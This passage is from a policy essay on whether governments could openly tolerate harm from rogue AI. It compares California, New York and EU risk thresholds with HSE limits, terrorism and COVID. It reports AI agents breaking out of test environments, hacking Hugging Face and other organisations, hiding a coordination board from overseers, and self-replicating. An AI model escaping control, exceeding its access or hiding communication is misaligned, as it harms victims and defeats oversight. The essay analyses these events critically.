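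HSE's criterion for industrial disasters also begins at fifty deaths, but unlike SB 53, HSE limits how likely such an accident may be. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and to report certain incidents, but no clause forbids them to release a model whose risk is too high.

New York's legislature tried to go further. The RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing any model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing amendments that removed the ban and brought it closer to California's law. The amended act takes effect in January 2027.

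| Rule | Harm it defines | Level of risk it allows |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage | None stated |
| RAISE Act, New York, as first passed | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage | Any that is not "unreasonable" |
| EU code of practice | Four kinds of large-scale risk, including loss of control | Whatever the company's own criteria allow |
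| Automated Vehicles Act, UK | Harm on the roads | That of a careful and competent human driver |

These definitions exclude nearly all of the 2026 incidents. Under SB 53, a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or injury, and the breaches in Australia and at Hugging Face apparently caused neither. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developers, but only outside testing. California's definition of loss of control would therefore not require a company to report what Albanese called unacceptable. Ordinary laws against hacking still apply, so California does not necessarily accept such breaches, but it is unclear how those laws apply when no person intended the attack.

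The European Union comes closest to directly addressing how much harm from AI is acceptable. Its AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to reduce risks until they judge the "residual risk" acceptable. For the most advanced general-purpose models, a code of practice published in July 2025 asks companies that sign it to set criteria for acceptable risk, and to proceed with a model only if it meets them. The four risks it names are loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

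### Who sets the limit

European regulators can assess how a company applies its criteria, but the company writes them, and those written so far are vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' published plans on how well they defined the risk they would tolerate, and every company scored below 25 per cent. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. The evaluation group METR (2025) wrote a template that companies can use to meet the European and Californian rules, but warned that it did not believe the template reduced risks to acceptable levels.

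There is a reasonable excuse for the vagueness. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argued that a limit on risk, such as a maximum yearly chance of a given number of deaths, is the better standard in principle, but that estimates of that chance are too unreliable to use in deciding whether to release a model. They recommended that companies rely mainly on limits to a model's capabilities, which companies can test, and use explicit limits on risk to help set those capability limits. A company that follows this advice still has to decide how much risk is too much, but it doesn't have to claim it can measure the risk exactly.

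Companies also have an interest in where the limit is set, since a stricter one could delay a product. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published five weeks after the hearing with OpenAI, lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, the first being the lack of any definition of acceptable harms or risk thresholds. The MPs argue that the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept. They are asking ministers to do for AI what earlier ministers did for the industrial sites on Canvey Island. Those earlier ministers could ask engineers how often a tank might fail, whereas today's ministers would have to choose a limit for rogue AI while their own advisers say they are highly uncertain.

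## Could a democracy openly tolerate some harm from rogue AI?

No government has tried this, so any answer must be inferred from how people have treated terrorism and other dangers. Britain has found it easier to live openly with some terrorism because attacks have not kept multiplying, most kill few people, and the public hears about them. It has also helped that much of the blame falls on the terrorists, and that stopping the remaining attacks would mean giving up freedoms that people value. Rogue AI could differ in each of these ways.

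### Would the harm stay level?

A terrorist group has to persuade people to join, which takes time, and the police can often arrest members about as fast as the group recruits them. Deaths in Northern Ireland stayed at dozens a year for most of two decades.

An AI system that could copy itself might spread more like an infection. If N is the number of rogue copies, g the rate at which they multiply and r the rate at which defenders remove them, then

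change in N = (g − r) × N

If g is 5 percentage points a month higher than r, the population grows by about 80 per cent in a year and becomes nearly 19 times as large in five years. If a government set its limit at 50 per cent above January's level, the population would pass it by October. If r were 5 points higher than g instead, the population would almost halve in a year. A fairly small change in effort could therefore determine whether the problem grows or dies out.

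The real rates could be much higher. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, describe experiments at the AI company Anthropic. They think small models may be months away from being able to spread across cheap devices such as Android TV boxes, with a doubling time of days. If the doubling time were a week, 1,000 copies would become a million in ten weeks. If defenders removed 8 per cent of the copies every day, the number would still double about every five weeks.

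Growth would slow as the copies ran out of devices. In a simple model with K vulnerable devices, the growth rate falls to g × (1 − N/K), and the population settles where N/K = 1 − r/g. If g is 10 per cent a day and r is 8 per cent, the copies end up on a fifth of the vulnerable devices. The harm could therefore stabilise, but its level would depend on how many devices are insecure, not on what ministers think tolerable. An AI system that learned to use new kinds of device would also raise K. In Zhou and Freeman's tests, one small model got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware.

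However, small populations of rogue agents might die out by themselves. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) is, according to its full title, about how collaboration "creates a population threshold for takeoff". Ecologists see a similar pattern, called an Allee effect, in animals that become too scarce to find mates or hunt together. If rogue agents similarly depend on one another, a government could keep their numbers below the threshold without finding every copy.

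The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 helped one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they turned an internal file server into a message board, where they shared discoveries and divided up the work. OpenAI wiped the board when it rebuilt the server after an outage, but the agents had built another by 8 July, three days after the company's security team opened an incident. This is discouraging for efforts to remove rogue agents, though it happened inside one company's systems and the agents were not copying themselves across the internet.

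Sourbut (2026) reports in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that full escape, in which an AI system keeps itself running outside its maker's control, was still hypothetical in October, so nobody can measure g or r yet. To show that the harm was stable, defenders would need to count active copies regularly across several new generations of models, because a better model could suddenly raise g.

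### The worst case

People in Britain can live with knife attacks partly because one knife attack does not make a nuclear one more likely. Terrorism could also produce a catastrophe, but the groups behind most attacks are far from able to cause one. The same kind of AI system, however, might cause a minor incident and then, a year or two later, a catastrophe.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) reports his warning and several objections to it. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said that OpenAI's agents had done what they were trained to do and that the security around them was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who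 sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called the Hugging Face breach negligence rather than a super-capable AI going rogue.

If the sceptics are right, better security should prevent many such incidents, which makes the worst case less frightening. But preventable incidents are also harder to tolerate, because a risk fails HSE's ALARP test if a company could have cheaply reduced it.

A government could reasonably claim that the worst case was limited if independent testers found that current systems could not keep themselves running after an escape, or could not reach power grids and hospitals. It would have to repeat the tests for each new generation of models. Even then, the claim would cover only the tested systems. OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including ones anyone can download, to match its own agents' abilities soon.

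### A culprit that made money

After a terrorist attack, people are angry with officials, but they usually blame the attacker too. A rogue AI has a maker, who was probably hoping to profit from it.

Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff studied a related kind of anger in a 2003 paper on what they called betrayal aversion. They asked people to choose between two cars with different air bags. With the first air bag, a driver in a serious crash had a 2 per cent chance of dying. With the second, the chance was 1 per cent, plus a 1 in 10,000 chance that the air bag itself would kill the driver. The second car was almost twice as safe, but in choices of this kind more than two-thirds of people took the more dangerous option. When the choice didn't involve betrayal, people preferred a risk of 1.01 per cent to one of 2 per cent, so they had understood the numbers. People also wanted harsher punishment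 for a crime if the offender had a duty to protect against that kind of harm.

Sunstein, the legal scholar who wrote about probability neglect, treats betrayal aversion as a moral rule of thumb that can lead people astray. Koehler and Gershoff (2005) disagreed with him in *betrayal aversion is reasonable*. Their position has some merit, because a society in which guards and safety devices sometimes attack people would lose more than the victims' lives. But anyone who picks the first air bag is still more likely to die.

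Similarly, *Betrayal Aversion* (Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, 2008) found that people in six countries were less willing to take a gamble when another person would decide the outcome than when chance would. Participants said how likely the good outcome had to be before they would take the gamble. An AI system is neither a person nor pure chance, and these experiments cannot show whether people would treat it as they would a person or as they would chance.

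Betrayal aversion probably applies to AI too, though this is an inference. Companies sell AI partly as protection. Anthropic, for example, has argued that the abilities that let criminals use its Claude models in cyberattacks also make Claude crucial for defence. If a defensive AI stopped a hundred attacks on hospitals and then caused one, hospitals would still be much safer with it, but many people might want to remove it, as people rejected the air bag.

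The company's conduct before an incident would add to the anger. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI's account says a team noticed the message board in late May, but the people who dealt with the July outage did not understand its significance.

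Having a maker to blame could also make the harm easier to tolerate. A court can order a company to compensate its victims, which terrorists rarely do, and a regulator can suspend its permits, as California did with Cruise's robotaxis. Researchers could test which effect is stronger by describing the same damage to different groups, attributing it to a terrorist, a foreign state or a company's runaway AI, and asking each group how often they would tolerate it.

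### A count that people believe

British ministers can say how many terrorist attacks there have been, and few people suspect them of hiding any. The AI incidents of 2026 became public much less reliably. In late July Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three organisations. Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* points out that the break-ins might have gone unnoticed if OpenAI had not disclosed its own incident less than two weeks earlier. In a letter published by Representative Casar's office, members of Congress asked for hearings and complained that Anthropic had failed to detect the attacks for months.

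The newsletter writer Kyle Saunders reports in *AIPolitics 25* that an OpenAI employee told TIME related incidents had been happening inside the company "for a while". In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and disclosed only 27 of the cases, about a third, according to *AI Agents Already Escaped Their Cages* (Coleman, 2026).

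Like California's reporting law, the EU's AI Act has gaps. The July breach was reportable under the Act, but Herbosch (2026) warns in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that future breaches may not be.

Some people also suspect companies of exaggerating. An article in Lawfare argues that warnings about AI's dangers also advertise its power, though it does not accuse OpenAI of staging the breach. A company that reports many incidents can therefore seem reckless to some readers and boastful to others. A believable count would probably need an outside body that could inspect companies' records, as air accident investigators do. One test of the companies' reporting would be whether it roughly matched that body's total.

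### What people get in return

Harm from rogue AI should in one respect be easier to tolerate than terrorism, because AI is useful. Road traffic may be a better comparison, since it kills people but hardly anyone wants to abolish it.

The comparison with traffic has limits. Most people endangered by traffic also travel by road, but a rogue AI could harm someone who had never used AI, while the profits went to a company's shareholders. As in Northern Ireland, the people in most danger might have the least say.

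The benefit must also be one that the public can't get without accepting the risk. The model that did most to cause the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, running in a test with reduced safeguards. The test was meant to show which safeguards such models need, but OpenAI later isolated its tests better and restricted their internet access, and the public lost nothing. A government might be able to defend some risk from AI that helps doctors find cancers, but it would struggle to defend the risk from a badly secured test, and many of the known incidents so far have come from such tests.

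### The end of zero COVID

New Zealand and Australia are recent examples of democracies that openly gave up on eliminating COVID-19. In 2020 both cut cases to very few or none by closing their borders and locking down when the virus appeared. By early October 2021 only 27 people in New Zealand had died of it, but an outbreak of the more infectious Delta variant in Auckland had continued through seven weeks of lockdown.

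On 4 October Ardern, the prime minister, said that "the return to zero is incredibly difficult", according to BusinessLIVE's *New Zealand opts for strategy to live with Covid-19* (2021). She said that the government had always planned to change its approach, that Delta had brought the change forward and that vaccines would support it. The Spinoff reported that Chris Hipkins, the minister in charge of the COVID-19 response, said more bluntly that the country could no longer eliminate the virus. *The week in politics* (Wilson, 2021) describes the confusion that followed. The old strategy had been simple and easy to communicate, but the government did not formally define the new one.

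Australian leaders had moved away from the goal of zero cases a few weeks earlier. Scott Morrison, the prime minister, compared endless lockdowns to staying in a cave, and Daniel Andrews, the premier of Victoria, conceded on 1 September that his state would not get back to zero. A national plan linked reopening to vaccinating 70 and then 80 per cent of people aged 16 and over. The government published modelling that forecast from a handful of deaths to more than a thousand in the first six months, depending on contact tracing and restrictions. This forecast came closer to a stated number of acceptable deaths than anything British ministers have said about terrorism, although it did not set a limit.

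Australian polls that August and September generally found majorities for reopening at the vaccination targets. In New Zealand, support for Ardern's Labour Party in 1News polls fell from 43 per cent in September 2021 to 37 per cent the following March, when it fell behind the opposition. Prices were rising and the opposition had a new leader, so the change of strategy explains at most part of the fall. COVID-19 was killing dozens of Australians a day when Morrison lost the May 2022 election, but it barely featured in the campaign.

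COVID-19 killed about 10,000 people in Australia in 2022, compared with about 2,000 in the previous two years together, and more than 2,000 people in New Zealand had died by the end of that year. In both countries, the average person's risk of dying from it in 2022 was very roughly 1 in 2,500, four times the maximum risk that HSE allows an industry to impose on the public. Neither government had knowingly chosen a risk this high, since most of the deaths came from Omicron, a still more infectious variant that scientists identified only in November 2021.

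The toll would have been far worse without vaccines. When Ardern spoke, about half of eligible New Zealanders had had both doses. The BMJ reported that her government was shortening the recommended gap between doses to three weeks and considering making vaccination compulsory for teachers. By mid-December about 90 per cent had had both. Hong Kong had also kept the virus out, but it lost control in early 2022, when many of its oldest residents were unvaccinated. About 9,000 of its 7.4 million people died within a few months, most of them elderly and unvaccinated.

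This precedent suggests that people can accept a large rise in risk if elimination has visibly failed and they have some protection. For rogue AI, the closest equivalent of a vaccine would be anything that makes each incident less harmful, such as secure software, reliable backups, and hospitals that can keep working without their computers. A government that announced a policy of suppression before these protections were in place would be closer to Hong Kong's position than to New Zealand's. Even with them, it would face a difficulty that Ardern did not face with Delta, because the public could blame a company for the harm.

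### Tolerance by default

A democracy might end up tolerating rogue AI without deciding to, because getting rid of it would do too much damage. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that shutting down a dangerous system could be "extraordinarily difficult" once it could copy itself and find its own computers. It cites a report for RAND that considers extreme countermeasures, such as shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics on the ground with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that nobody would have the authority to enforce a shutdown everywhere.

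In 2024 one faulty software update grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world. A deliberate shutdown of the internet would do far more damage. If rogue copies of an AI were stealing computing power and committing some fraud, most governments would probably leave the internet on.

People already live with similar harm from malware and cybercrime. Conficker, a worm that infected millions of computers from 2008, was still on hundreds of thousands of them a decade later. Sourbut says that cybercrime does trillions of dollars of damage a year and calls the problem "largely manageable". Even Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which was the victim of the July attack, thought existing cyber laws were probably sufficient, according to Bolt (2026), in *Even After an AI Cyberattack, Hugging Face’s CEO Says We Doesn’t Need*. But he runs an AI company, so he may be less keen on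 new rules than another victim would be.

A democracy would be more likely to openly tolerate some harm from rogue AI if change were gradual. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how engineers come to ignore near misses because nothing terrible has followed the earlier ones. The public could come to ignore breaches in the same way.

But people who put up with rogue AI because nobody could remove it would be enduring the risk rather than tolerating it in HSE's sense, much as people in parts of Belfast endured paramilitaries. The argument also depends on the harm staying small and fairly steady, since an expensive shutdown becomes worth considering if the harm keeps doubling.

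### Would one grave incident end the tolerance?

Some people who worry about AI expect the public's patience to end suddenly. They talk about "warning shots", incidents serious enough to change policy but which humanity survives. *Warning shots*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that such events change institutions, and gives the example of Sputnik, the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 shocked the United States. *Preparing for a warning shot*, on the same forum, argues that an incident could make pauses and compulsory oversight politically possible, but that governments could also respond badly. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* (2024) counts a warning shot as convincing only if more than half of policy-makers then want to stop AI development.

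Others doubt that any incident would be enough. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, lists eight requirements. The event has to be likely, and it has to come in time, suddenly and unexpectedly. It has to make a strong impression, be attributed to AI, and turn people against AI development. Politicians also need a response ready to adopt. A pandemic that somebody created with AI's help could fail to meet these requirements because nobody could prove where it came from. After a cyberattack, people might call for more AI to defend them.

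The July breach, which OpenAI called a "warning shot", was a partial test of such tolerance. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) notes that politicians had largely ignored earlier incidents, including AI-assisted attacks on nine Mexican government agencies, and suggests that this one had more effect partly because the companies themselves said it mattered. On 3 August the leaders of a House subcommittee demanded a briefing, and fifteen Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records. By September, members of both parties were floating proposals, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026). Casar and his colleagues wanted regulation to make sure such incidents "never happen again", which implies eliminating the harm rather than tolerating some of it.

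OpenAI delayed some training, but no government responded to the breach by shutting down a company. Part of the response was to strengthen defences, as the LessWrong post predicts for cyberattacks. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that the incident led the chipmaker Nvidia to launch an industry security alliance. However, the breach killed nobody, so it is weak evidence of how people would react to deaths.

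If a runaway AI killed people, the incident would probably meet more of the eight requirements than a pandemic would. The deaths would be sudden and shocking, and the maker's records might show whose model was responsible. Betrayal aversion would make it harder for companies to present more AI as the remedy. This is all inference, but a demand for a shutdown seems more likely than not, particularly if the company had ignored warnings.

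Governments can also act quickly. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals using two of its models, because of what officials later described as a narrow way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide within hours, according to Senator Warner's office (2026).

An order like that works on models that run on a company's own servers, but it would not stop copies already running on other people's machines. For those, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) says "there is no single off switch". A government could give in to demands to close the company while the copies kept running. Both predictions would then have come true, and ministers would be tolerating a harm they had just promised to end.
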